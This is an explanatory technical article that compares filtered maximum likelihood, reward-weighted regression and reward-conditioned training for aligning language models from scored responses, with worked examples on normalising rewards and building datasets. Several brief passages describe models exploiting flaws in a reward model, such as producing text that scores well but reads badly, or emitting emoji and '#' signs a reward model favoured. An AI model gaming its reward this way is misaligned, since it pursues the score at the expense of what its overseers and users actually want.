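# Aligning language models from scored samples: reward-weighted regression, filtered maximum likelihood and the Decision Transformer compared

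## Training a language model on answers that already have scores

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the text so far. Training on large amounts of writing from the internet makes it good at continuing documents, but not necessarily at answering questions. Aligning the model means training it further so that it gets better at what people want from it, which is to follow requests, state facts correctly and do no harm. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) established the standard method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT using demonstrations from about 40 contractors, and then the contractors' rankings of the models' answers.

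That recipe ends in reinforcement learning, during which the model keeps producing new answers as it trains. It takes less compute to start from existing answers that already have scores and fit the model to them with nearly the same loss that pretraining uses. Filtered maximum likelihood trains only on the answers with high scores. Reward-weighted regression trains on all of them and gives the high-scoring ones more weight. The Decision Transformer approach includes each answer's score in the model's input during training, then puts a high score in the input when the model is used. The three methods differ by only a line or two of code, but they treat bad answers quite differently and so rest on different assumptions about the data.

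### Prompts, responses and the next-token loss

A prompt $x$ is the text that a user sends, and a response $y$ is the text that the model returns. Both are sequences of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in the response the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the product of these probabilities along the response is the probability of the whole:

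$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. The model defines a probability distribution over responses for each prompt, so it is a policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that picks actions. The people and models that wrote the responses in a training set together define another policy, called the data policy.

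The next-token loss is the negative logarithm of that product, $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. Suppose a response has two tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, so the response has probability 0.1 and the loss is 2.3. If training raises the two probabilities to 0.9 and 0.8, the loss falls to 0.33.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) lowers this loss on a collection of given responses. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that SFT uses the same loss function as pretraining, except that the trainer masks out the prompt so that the model learns to produce responses and not to predict what users type. Every response counts equally, which *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows by writing a weight of 1 in front of each example's gradient. Filtering and reward weighting both amount to replacing that 1 with another number.

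### Where the scores come from

A reward $r(x, y)$ is a number that scores a response to a prompt. It can come from a person, from a program that checks the answer to a sum, or from a reward model, which is a second model that predicts which responses people prefer. A common way to build one is to take a language model and add a small layer that outputs a single number for the whole text. The training data are comparisons: for one prompt, a person has marked response $y_w$ as better than response $y_l$. The loss for such a pair is

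$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The formula comes from the Bradley-Terry model of preference, in which the chance that a judge prefers one item to another depends only on the difference between their scores. A difference of 0 means an even chance, 1 means 73%, and 3 means 95%. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank four to nine responses to a prompt and trained on every pair in the ranking.

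The loss depends only on differences between rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward leaves it unchanged, and a reward of zero has no meaning until someone chooses a reference point. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scale so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero. Each comparison also concerns two answers to the same prompt, so the loss alone does not determine whether a 1.5 on one prompt is better than a 1.0 on another. This matters to anyone who wants to apply a single cut-off to a whole dataset.

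### Online training with PPO, and what offline training removes

Reinforcement learning aims at the highest expected reward. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) sets this objective beside the SFT loss, and the contrast is mostly a matter of who wrote the responses:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x, y)\big], \qquad L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y) \sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

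The average on the left is over the model's own responses, which change as the model changes, while the average on the right is over a fixed dataset $D$.

A reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, and a policy that pursues its score without restraint can drift into text that scores well and reads badly. Trainers therefore usually charge the policy for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, typically the model as it stood after SFT. They measure the distance by the KL divergence:

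$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The divergence is in nats when the logarithms are natural. If the reference model gives two answers equal probability and the new policy gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.37 nats. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.51 nats, because the divergence is not symmetric. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

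Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to raise the reward under this penalty. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and at each token the trainer subtracts a penalty for departing from the SFT model. Another network, the critic, estimates how much reward to expect from each point in a response. The update raises the probability of tokens that led to more reward than the critic estimated and lowers the probability of those that led to less, with a limit on how far one update should move the policy. The updated policy then generates new responses, and the process repeats. Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback*, count four models that must be available throughout: the policy in training (the actor), the critic, a frozen copy of the initial policy for the penalty,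 and the reward model. When all four are large, one machine cannot hold them, and engineers have to run them as separate modules that pass samples and scores to one another.

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) defines offline reinforcement learning as learning from a fixed, limited dataset, without gathering more data by acting. For a language model, this means that the reward model scores each response once, before the final training run starts, and the trainer can then unload it. The policy generates no samples while it trains. The three methods also need no critic, because they use the reward as it stands and do not compare it with a running estimate. They have no explicit KL term, so they need no frozen copy of the initial policy. Only one model remains in memory, and training resembles ordinary SFT.

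Training is offline if the set of scored responses stays fixed, even if the model itself wrote them a week earlier. The policy therefore gets no scores for new responses that become more likely as it trains, which is why Chen and colleagues call the offline setting harder. If the dataset holds no good answer to some kind of prompt, the trainer has none to select or weight up. The question of coverage is whether the data contain, for each prompt, responses as good as those wanted.

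### Three losses for a scored answer

A score indicates how good an answer is but doesn't provide a better one. In *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019) explain that supervised learning supplies an error, the gap between what the model did and what it should have done, while reinforcement learning supplies only an evaluation. They cite Barto and Dietterich, who supposed in 2004 that there is in general no way to convert a reinforcement learning problem into a supervised one. Filtering, weighting and conditioning nevertheless use the answer already in the dataset as a supervised target, and the reward determines how that answer enters the loss.

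| Method | Loss on one scored example $(x, y, r)$ | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ | none |
| Filtered maximum likelihood | $-\mathbf{1}[r > t]\,\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ | threshold $t$ |
| Reward-weighted regression | $-\exp(r/\beta)\,\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ | temperature $\beta$ |
| Reward-conditioned training | $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, r)$ | target reward, chosen at use |

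$\mathbf{1}[r > t]$ equals 1 when the reward $r$ exceeds the threshold $t$ and 0 otherwise. Filtered maximum likelihood discards bad answers, reward-weighted regression gives them less weight, and reward-conditioned training keeps them at full weight but labels them as bad.

For example, a dataset might contain two responses to the prompt "Which city is the capital of Australia?", "Canberra" with a reward of 2 and "Sydney" with a reward of −1. SFT weights both equally, so a model that fit the data perfectly would say "Sydney" half the time. Filtering with a threshold of 0 leaves only "Canberra". Reward weighting with $\beta = 1$ gives the two answers weights of 7.4 and 0.37, so a perfectly fitted model would still say "Sydney" about 5% of the time. With conditioning, the model learns to say "Canberra" when the input contains a reward of 2 and "Sydney" when it contains −1, so the user has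 to include the 2 to get the correct answer.

No weight in the table is negative, so the loss never directly lowers the probability of "Sydney". That probability falls only because the probability of "Canberra" rises. PPO, by contrast, can directly lower the probability of a response that did worse than expected. *RLHF in an SFT Way* (2025) derives an offline loss with exponential weights as a substitute for online reinforcement learning. It presents the absence of negative weights as an advantage because negative weights can make training unstable.

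Papers use different names for these methods. Hu and colleagues at NVIDIA, who compared all three, call two of them "filtering alignment" and "conditional alignment" in one version of their paper, and "maximum likelihood with filtering" and "the Decision Transformer" in another. "Rejection sampling" usually means filtering applied to responses that the model itself wrote.

### Where the three ideas come from

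Reward-weighted regression began in robot control. In *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control* (2007), Peters and Schaal wanted a robot arm to learn the motor commands that move its hand along a desired path, without an exact model of the arm's mechanics. Building on a probabilistic framework that Dayan and Hinton published in 1997, they transformed the rewards into non-negative weights that preserved their order. They then fitted the controller to the commands it had already tried, weighting each in proportion to its transformed reward. Their controllers add normally distributed noise to a predicted command, so the fit reduces to weighted least squares, which is why the method is called regression. A language model has a distribution over tokens instead of a normal distribution, so the weighted squared error becomes a weighted next-token loss.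 Peters and Schaal's simulated robots kept acting and collecting new data under the improved controller, whereas the offline version for text fits the model to one fixed batch.

Filtering is harder to date, since people have always chosen what to train on. For language models, Hu and colleagues credit Solaiman and Dennison, who in 2021 fine-tuned models on a small dataset that they had curated to reflect particular values, without using a numerical threshold. In the Decision Transformer paper, Chen and colleagues filtered by score to check their own method. They suspected that a model conditioned on high reward might merely be imitating the best part of its data, so they built a baseline, "percentile behaviour cloning", that sorts the data by total reward and imitates only the top X per cent. At 100 per cent it is plain imitation, the counterpart of SFT, and as X shrinks it approaches copying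 the single best run.

Conditioning comes from two lines of work, one in text generation and one in reinforcement learning. The first uses control tokens, markers at the front of a document that state some property of the text after them. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) traces this practice through Keskar and colleagues (2019) and Fan and colleagues (2018) to Ficler and Goldberg (2017). The second starts with *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019). Standard reinforcement learning predicts rewards from actions, whereas Schmidhuber's system takes the desired reward as an input, in a command such as "get so much reward within so much time", and learns which actions go with it. The training examples come from hindsight, because any past stretch of behaviour is a correct demonstration of how to earn the reward it received.

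Srivastava and colleagues turned the proposal into a working algorithm and explained what it learns. In the simplest case, it learns how often a given action came first among all recorded stretches that began in the same state and earned the same reward over the same number of steps. For text, the term $\pi_\theta(y \mid x, r)$ in the table can likewise be read as the fraction of answers to $x$ with score $r$ that were $y$. To use the trained model, one requests a high reward; the tutorial *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes setting the input to the maximum reward.

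Chen and colleagues then used a transformer, the architecture behind GPT models, for this task. They trained it on sequences that repeat three items: the reward still to come, the state, and the action. This was a new use of the architecture in games and simulated robots. A language model is already a transformer that predicts sequences, so applying the Decision Transformer to text requires no change to the network. Hu and colleagues write the score as a number between the user's instruction and the response, and otherwise use standard SFT.

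### One decision and one reward

In Chen and colleagues' tasks, a run consists of many actions. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and may give a reward, which the program subtracts from the target before requesting the next action. A single answer to a single prompt doesn't require this updating. As Lambert explains, the prompt is the state and the complete response is the action. The reward model scores the response as a whole, and the next prompt comes from the dataset regardless of the response. Researchers call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine, where one pull brings one payout. Because there is only one action, the reward still to come is the score for that response.

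Training on complete answers that already have scores avoids much of the difficulty of offline learning elsewhere. There is no need to estimate the eventual value of an unfinished run or work out which of many actions earned the reward. Luck also plays a smaller part. Srivastava and colleagues warn that their way of choosing a target assumes that rewards seen once are repeatable, an assumption that fails in environments with enough randomness. A fixed reward model always gives the same response to the same prompt the same score, though that score may be wrong.

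The simplification ignores differences in quality within a response. All the tokens share one reward, so a false sentence in an otherwise good paragraph gets the same weight, or the same label, as the sentences around it. Conversations over several turns can bring back the longer chain of decisions, since what the model says in one turn affects what the user asks in the next.

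## Collecting, scoring and normalising the data

Filtering, weighting and conditioning all start from a dataset of prompts, responses and rewards. Building it involves collecting the responses, scoring them, putting the scores on a common scale and saving what the chosen loss needs. Each step affects which responses count as good, and a mistake in any of them can easily look like a fault in the method after training.

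### Where the responses come from

Human demonstrations are usually competent, but most prompts have only one, so there is no better or worse answer to compare it with. Preference pairs supply two answers to the same prompt, and both are useful. The rejected answer is only known to be worse than its partner, so a reward model may still give it a high score. If it is bad, reward-conditioned training can use it as an example of a low-scoring answer. Samples from the model itself are easy to generate, and the trainer can draw as many per prompt as the budget allows, though few will be much better than the model's usual output.

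Hu and colleagues took about a third of their 100,000 responses from their SFT model and the rest from their demonstration and preference datasets. The model used greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every position and so gives the same answer to a prompt each time. This adds only one answer per prompt, so the data don't show how much the model's answers vary.

Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) explain in *RAFT* that, in the theory of offline learning, a dataset has to include every choice the best possible policy might make if the learned policy is to compete with it. No text dataset can do this, because the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, need a similar condition to prove that their offline loss has a single best solution,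 which is that the data policy can produce exactly the responses that the reference model can. Sampling from the reference model meets that condition in theory, but a handful of samples per prompt covers very few of the possible responses. A more practical aim is to collect at least one answer of the wanted quality for each prompt.

Whether a source of answers helps depends on how good the model already is. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the preferred answers from two datasets and measured its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of chat answers. The win rate rose from 18.1% to 23.0% with Magpie-Air, whose answers came from a stronger model, but fell to 9.8% with UltraFeedback, whose answers were worse than the model's own. Most of the more elaborate methods in their study did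 best on UltraFeedback when samples from the model replaced the dataset's answers.

Where a program can check the answers, more sampling can also increase the number of problems with at least one correct answer. In *DART-Math*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model more than 100 attempts at each of 500 competition problems, and it solved 90% of them at least once.

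### What the score covers

Each response usually gets one score, from a reward model or a checking program. A reward model can rank two acceptable answers, but the zero point of its scores is arbitrary. Dong and colleagues trained two reward models on the same comparisons and had to subtract 4.82 from one model's scores and 14.4 from the other's to bring the starting policy's reward to about zero.

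A checker's scores have a fixed meaning but less detail. Tong and colleagues compare the final answer with the known solution, and note that a correct final answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning. Matrenok and colleagues score programming problems by the fraction of test cases the code passes. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) extends checking to subjects where a program cannot easily compare answers, by asking a language model whether the response matches a reference answer.

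Scores can also cover part of a response. The trainer could then weight each part's loss separately, or drop the weak parts and keep the rest. Normalising these finer scores takes more care. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) scored short segments for use in PPO and first normalised all the scores with one mean and one standard deviation, which did not train a good model. Responses tend to open with greetings and similar phrases that earn low rewards, so the opening segments got strongly negative scores simply because of their position. The paper instead fitted the normalising functions by regression.

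The same choice arises for the steps of a conversation. *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues, 2025) gives a three-step conversation one reward and applies it equally to everything the model said.

### One scale for the dataset or one for each prompt

Hu and colleagues normalise rewards over the whole dataset by subtracting the mean $\mu$ of all the rewards and dividing by their standard deviation $s$. The alternative is to normalise each prompt separately, using the mean $\mu(x)$ and standard deviation $s(x)$ of the rewards for its answers.

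$$z_{\text{dataset}} = \frac{r(x, y) - \mu}{s}, \qquad z_{\text{prompt}} = \frac{r(x, y) - \mu(x)}{s(x)}$$

Suppose that prompt A is easy and its four answers have rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1, while prompt B is hard and its four answers have rewards of 0, −1, −2 and −3. The mean over all eight answers is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 2.29. The mean is 2.5 for A alone and −1.5 for B alone, and the standard deviation is 1.12 for each.

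| Answer | Reward | Dataset-wide score | Per-prompt score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 4 | 1.53 | 1.34 |
| A2 | 3 | 1.09 | 0.45 |
| A3 | 2 | 0.65 | −0.45 |
| A4 | 1 | 0.22 | −1.34 |
| B1 | 0 | −0.22 | 1.34 |
| B2 | −1 | −0.65 | 0.45 |
| B3 | −2 | −1.09 | −0.45 |
| B4 | −3 | −1.53 | −1.34 |

A4's dataset-wide score is above average and B1's is below, even though A4 is the worst answer to the easy prompt and B1 is the best answer to the hard one. A filter with a threshold of 0 would keep every answer to prompt A and none to prompt B. A reward-conditioned model's training data would contain no positive scores for prompt B, so requesting one for that prompt would go beyond the data.

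The reason is that a reward's distance from the overall mean has two parts:

$$r(x, y) - \mu = \underbrace{\big(r(x, y) - \mu(x)\big)}_{\text{how good the answer is for its prompt}} + \underbrace{\big(\mu(x) - \mu\big)}_{\text{how easy the prompt is}}$$

For A4 this is −1.5 + 2 = 0.5, and for B1 it is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. In both cases the prompt's term is larger in magnitude than the answer's. The variance of the eight rewards is 5.25. The gap between the two prompts' means contributes 4 of this, and differences between answers to the same prompt contribute 1.25, so about three-quarters of the variation in the dataset-wide score reflects the prompt.

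With a typical reward model, the part of the reward that depends only on the prompt may not measure how easy the prompt is. The model is trained on comparisons between responses to the same prompt, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows that these leave a separate offset $c(x)$ undetermined for each prompt. Adding 4 to all the rewards for prompt B would make them identical to those for prompt A and fit the comparisons equally well. Subtracting the prompt's mean reward removes $c(x)$, whatever its value.

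Dong and colleagues call comparing rewards across prompts "meaningless" for this reason, and they keep the best of several answers to each prompt. To test this choice, they took a random fifth of the prompts, shifted the rewards of all answers by a common amount between −0.75 and 1, and added random noise to each answer's reward. Their method still performed well. A common shift can't change which answer to a prompt is best, so only the noise could have hurt performance. They concede that ranking the whole dataset needs fewer samples, since it requires only one answer per prompt.

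The rewards would be comparable across prompts if the training comparisons included answers to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory allows such comparisons, and argues that they can improve annotation quality because the answers differ more on average. Programs that check answers also give scores that mean the same thing for every prompt. Even with a common scale, though, easy prompts can still crowd out hard ones.

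### What per-prompt scores lose

After per-prompt normalisation, the scores no longer show whether every answer to a prompt is bad. If all four answers to B are wrong and B1 is the least wrong, B1 still gets 1.34, the same as an excellent answer to A. Where an absolute standard exists, such as a correctness check, the trainer can apply it first and normalise the scores of the answers that pass.

Dividing by each prompt's standard deviation can exaggerate tiny differences in reward. Four answers with rewards of 2.01, 2.00, 2.00 and 1.99 get scores of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, although differences that small are probably noise. The division also gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. With right-or-wrong rewards, a single correct answer among eight gets a score of 2.65, whereas each correct answer gets 1 when half of the eight are correct. *Magistral* (2025), the report on Mistral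 AI's reasoning model of that name, gives this extra weight as its reason for normalising over small batches of mixed prompts. Its own comparison found no significant difference in performance between normalising per prompt, per batch or not at all.

If all the answers to a prompt have the same reward, the standard deviation is zero and the per-prompt score is undefined. This is common with right-or-wrong rewards. *SwS* (2025), which generated new mathematics problems for training, found that the two largest groups were problems its models always solved and problems they never solved. Only about 35% of the problems had success rates between 25% and 75%. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* sets the scores to zero when the rewards have no spread. A score of zero removes an example from the update in online reinforcement learning, but in reward-weighted regression it gives the example a weight of $\exp(0)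 = 1$, so the model would train on equally wrong answers as if they were demonstrations. The trainer has to drop such prompts explicitly.

*REINFORCE++* (2025), an online method, normalises over the whole batch instead of within each prompt, and clips extreme values. The argument for using the whole batch, according to *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025), is that too much optimisation within one prompt can encourage the model to exploit flaws in the reward and can harm generalisation, especially when the answers are all alike.

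Mukherjee and colleagues ran the closest offline test. They sampled three conversations per task and fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on them, weighting each conversation either by its raw reward or by its reward normalised within the task. Normalised rewards gave the best accuracy of any method in 7 of 12 experiments, but the gap between the two weightings was often small. On one science benchmark, accuracy was 68.1% against 65.0%, with a standard error of about 3 points on each figure. On a mathematics tutoring benchmark, accuracy rose from 8.7% to 19.3%, while the average reward fell from 2.38 to 1.88 out of 10. The test doesn't isolate the effect of normalisation, because the normalised rewards served directly as weights, negative values included. Training therefore lowered the probability of below-average conversations, which exponential weights never do.

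The experiments are therefore inconclusive, but for reward models trained on same-prompt comparisons, the algebra supports a compromise of subtracting each prompt's mean and then dividing all the centred rewards by one standard deviation computed over the dataset. Subtracting the mean removes the part of the reward that training left undetermined, whereas dividing by each prompt's own standard deviation has no such justification. For prompts A and B, the compromise gives the same scores as before, because their answers are equally spread out.

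### Prompts with only one answer

When a prompt has only one scored answer, that answer's reward equals the prompt's mean reward, so per-prompt normalisation needs another baseline. Such data are plentiful. Richemond and colleagues give the example of a user who clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on one response. They train a second network to estimate a baseline $V(x)$ from the prompt alone, and compare each reward with that estimate. A constant baseline would lead to the right policy only if every prompt had the same $V(x)$. A trainer using one of the three simpler losses could do something similar by fitting a small model to predict the average reward for a prompt.

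Matrenok and colleagues instead sample between 1 and 20 extra answers per prompt from the reference model before training. They score these answers and replace the training answer's reward with its quantile, the fraction of the reference answers that score no higher. If the reference answers to B had rewards of 0, −1, −2 and −3, B1 would get 1 and B2 would get 0.75, and the corresponding answers to A would get the same values. The quantile depends only on the order of the rewards, so the reward model's scale does not affect it.

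The number of reference answers needed depends on where the training answers come from. When they came from the model itself, more reference answers kept improving the result. When they came from a stronger model, one to three reference answers were enough, because most training answers scored near or above the top of the reference answers. Quantile scores are less useful for filtering or weighting in this second case, because if nearly every answer has a quantile close to 1, the score can't separate good answers from very good ones.

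### What goes into the training file

The training file holds only the kept pairs for filtering, every pair with its weight for reward-weighted regression, and every pair with its reward tag for conditioning. For B1, the best answer to the hard prompt, the choice of normalisation changes all three:

| Method | B1 with dataset-wide scores | B1 with per-prompt scores |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering, $t = 0$ | dropped | kept |
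| Reward weighting, $\beta = 1$ | weight 0.80 | weight 3.83 |
| Reward conditioning | tag −0.22 | tag 1.34 |

Keeping the raw reward, prompt identifier and source with each sample lets the trainer change the normalisation without scoring everything again.

### Length, duplicates and uneven sampling

Response length can act as an unintended weight in the loss. Hu and colleagues sum the loss over a response's tokens and multiply the sum by the reward weight. A 500-token answer contributes ten times as many terms as a 50-token answer with the same reward, so it usually has a larger effect on the model's parameters. Averaging the loss over each response's tokens removes this difference.

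Averaging the loss over a response's tokens weights each response by one over its length, which teaches the model to prefer short answers. Suppose a prompt has two answers with equal rewards, one ten times as long as the other. A model that fits the summed loss perfectly gives each answer a probability of 50%, while one that fits the averaged loss perfectly gives the short answer 91%. Summing is therefore the right choice for reproducing the weighted data, though averaging keeps long answers from dominating the updates. Software libraries differ in which they use by default, so the setting is worth checking.

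Duplicates also act as weights, since an answer that appears three times contributes its loss three times. They often arise when datasets overlap. Hu and colleagues used the Open Assistant collection both for demonstrations and for preferences, so the same text could enter their mixture twice. Such copies should be removed, but repeats among independent samples from a model reflect how probable that answer is under the model, and removing them makes rare answers look more common than they are.

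Unequal numbers of answers per prompt have the same effect on a larger scale. A prompt with eight answers counts eight times as much as a prompt with one. Filtering can create this imbalance even when every prompt starts with the same number of samples. Tong and colleagues examined MetaMathQA, a dataset built by sampling solutions to mathematics problems and keeping the correct ones. The hardest of its five levels had the most original problems, but 51.1% of those problems had no correct new solution, and the level supplied only 10.5% of the dataset's solutions.

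They corrected this by sampling until each problem had 40 correct solutions, or a number proportional to its difficulty, with a cap on attempts so that sampling would stop on unsolvable problems. Models trained on these sets did better than models trained on a set of the same size built with equal sampling. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) instead samples in rounds, with 2, then 10, then 100 attempts as the problems get harder. If no further sampling is possible, dividing each answer's weight by the number of answers to its prompt restores the balance between prompts, but it doesn't help a prompt with no good answer.

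### Checks before training

Most of these problems show up in simple statistics, which take minutes to compute:

- A histogram of rewards for each source. If human demonstrations all score above the model's samples, a dataset-wide threshold mostly selects a source, and the style of that source comes with it.
- The rewards for each prompt, and the share of the total variance that lies between prompts. For A and B that share is 76%, which is a clear warning against a single cut-off. The same table shows which prompts have no spread and which have no acceptable answer.
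- The correlation between reward and length, computed within each prompt. Over the whole dataset the correlation can mislead, because some prompts call for long answers and may also earn high rewards. Matrenok and colleagues measure each answer's length against that of other answers to the same prompt.
- Counts of exact duplicates and of answers per prompt, before and after filtering.
- A reading of the highest-scoring answers. In an early version of their experiments, Dong and colleagues had a reward model that favoured emoji and the "#" sign, and the model they were training soon produced both at random. A sharp fall in the diversity of the filtered data gave the problem away, and they cleaned or deleted the affected samples.

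The length check matters even when the reward model has been trained to resist length bias. Matrenok and colleagues used such a model and found that methods that learned directly from its scores showed little bias, but methods that learned only which of two answers scored higher clearly favoured longer answers. They conjecture that reducing the scores to win-or-lose labels discards the correction for length. A filter also reduces each score to a yes or no, so it could bring the bias back in the same way, although they did not test one.

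## Training only on high-reward answers (filtered maximum likelihood)

Filtered maximum likelihood needs no new training code, since ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the answers that pass the filter minimises its loss:

$$L_{\text{filter}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\mathbf{1}[r(x,y) > t]\,\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big]$$

### What the model learns to imitate

Let $\pi_D(y \mid x)$ be the data policy. A model that fits the kept answers perfectly reproduces the data policy restricted to answers above $t$, with their probabilities scaled up so that they sum to one again:

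$$\pi_t(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_D(y \mid x)\,\mathbf{1}[r(x,y) > t]}{Z_t(x)}, \qquad Z_t(x) = \sum_y \pi_D(y \mid x)\,\mathbf{1}[r(x,y) > t]$$

$Z_t(x)$ is the chance that an answer from the data policy passes the filter. The loss for a single prompt shows why $\pi_t$ is the target:

$$-\sum_y \pi_D(y \mid x)\,\mathbf{1}[r(x,y) > t]\,\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = Z_t(x)\,\Big[H(\pi_t) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_t \,\|\, \pi_\theta)\Big]$$

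The entropy $H(\pi_t)$ measures how spread out the target is and does not depend on the model. The loss is therefore smallest when the KL divergence is zero, which happens only when the model equals $\pi_t$.

Suppose the data policy gives three answers to a prompt, with probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60% and rewards of 3, 1 and −1. A threshold of 0 removes the last answer and raises the target probabilities of the other two to 25% and 75%. The expected reward rises from 0 to 1.5. The best answer is still only a third as likely as the second-best, because the filter ignores how far above the threshold an answer scores.

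The factor $Z_t(x)$ also gives more weight to prompts whose answers pass more often. Tong and colleagues found this imbalance in MetaMathQA. The weighting would not affect a model that could fit every prompt perfectly, but a real model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so training favours the easy ones.

### Why imitating good answers raises the reward

The filtered loss contains no expected reward, but for right-or-wrong rewards the two are closely linked. Let the reward be 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and let $p$ be the share of the data policy's answers that are correct. The expected reward $J(\theta)$ is the model's chance of answering correctly. It can also be an average over the data policy's answers, provided that each one carries a correction for how much more or less likely the model is to give it:

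$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_D}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_D(y \mid x)}\; r(x,y)\right]$$

This step assumes that the data policy can produce every answer the model can. For any positive number $u$, $u \ge 1 + \log u$, with equality only at $u = 1$. Applying this to the ratio gives

$$J(\theta) \;\ge\; p + p\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in D^+}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_D(y \mid x)\big]$$

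where $D^+$ is the set of correct answers. Only $\log \pi_\theta$ depends on the model, so lowering the filtered loss raises a lower bound on the expected reward. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* gives this proof, following Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*. Its final formula drops the constants and leaves $J(\theta) \ge p\,\mathbb{E}[\log \pi_\theta]$. That is true but uninformative on its own, since the right-hand side is never above zero. The constants are needed to see how tight the bound is.

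For a prompt with one correct answer, which the data policy gives 40% of the time, the bound works out as follows:

| Model's chance of answering correctly | Lower bound from the filtered loss |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 1.00 | 0.77 |

The bound is exact when the model matches the data policy. It loosens as training moves the model away from that policy, because the ratio moves away from 1.

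A loose bound can rank two models differently from the reward. Suppose the prompt has two correct answers, which the data policy gives 30% and 10% of the time. A model that gives them 75% and 25% of the time and one that gives them 99% and 1% of the time are both always right, but the bound is 0.77 for the first and only 0.53 for the second. The filtered loss, unlike the reward, penalises the second model for rarely giving one of the correct answers. This preserves variety, but a small model may use capacity to reproduce several correct answers to one prompt while it still gets other prompts wrong.

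According to *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), training without negative examples keeps the model closer to the data policy, which limits how far it can improve before the trainer has to draw new samples.

Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by weighting the kept answers, and say this can improve on plain SFT. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) used their method as a baseline and gives the weight as the model's current probability divided by a reference model's, with clipping limits of 0.2 and 1.8 to prevent extreme weights.

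A tighter bound does not guarantee a better model. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* tested Dynamic Fine-Tuning, which weights each example by the model's own probability for it and has a provably tighter bound than SFT. With 10,000 training examples, Dynamic Fine-Tuning raised average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks from 12.6% to 27.8%, while SFT raised it to 16.7%. On medical questions, Dynamic Fine-Tuning lowered accuracy from 31.4% to 29.2%, while SFT raised it to 33.4%. The paper attributes the drop to a feedback loop in which examples that already have a high probability under the model get more weight, which raises their probability further and reduces the influence of the rest.

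Adding a KL penalty raised the two averages to 28.8% and 42.0%. It also raised memory use for a 7-billion-parameter model from 39 to 88 gigabytes, which removes much of the simplicity that makes filtering attractive.

### Choosing the rule

The indicator in the loss can stand for any of several filtering rules. A fixed threshold keeps every answer above a given score. A percentile rule keeps a top fraction of the answers, such as the highest-scoring quarter. A best-$k$ rule keeps the $k$ highest-scoring answers to each prompt, and a pass/fail check keeps the answers that a program or judge accepts.

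The two prompts from the previous section show how much the choice matters. The answers to prompt A have rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and those to prompt B have rewards of 0, −1, −2 and −3. In the table, the gain is how far the kept answers score above the average for their own prompt. The last row assumes a check that only A1, A2 and A3 pass.

| Rule | Kept from A | Kept from B | Mean reward | Mean gain |
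|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset-wide score above 0 | all four | none | 2.5 | 0 |
| Top quarter of the dataset | A1, A2 | none | 3.5 | 1 |
| Per-prompt score above 0 | A1, A2 | B1, B2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Best answer to each prompt | A1 | B1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Pass/fail check | A1, A2, A3 | none | 3 | 0.5 |

The dataset-wide threshold produces zero gain, even though it raises the mean reward of the data from 0.5 to 2.5. It removes the hard prompt and keeps every answer to the easy one, prompt A, so the model would learn exactly what SFT on prompt A would have taught it. The mean reward of the kept data can therefore be a misleading measure of a filter.

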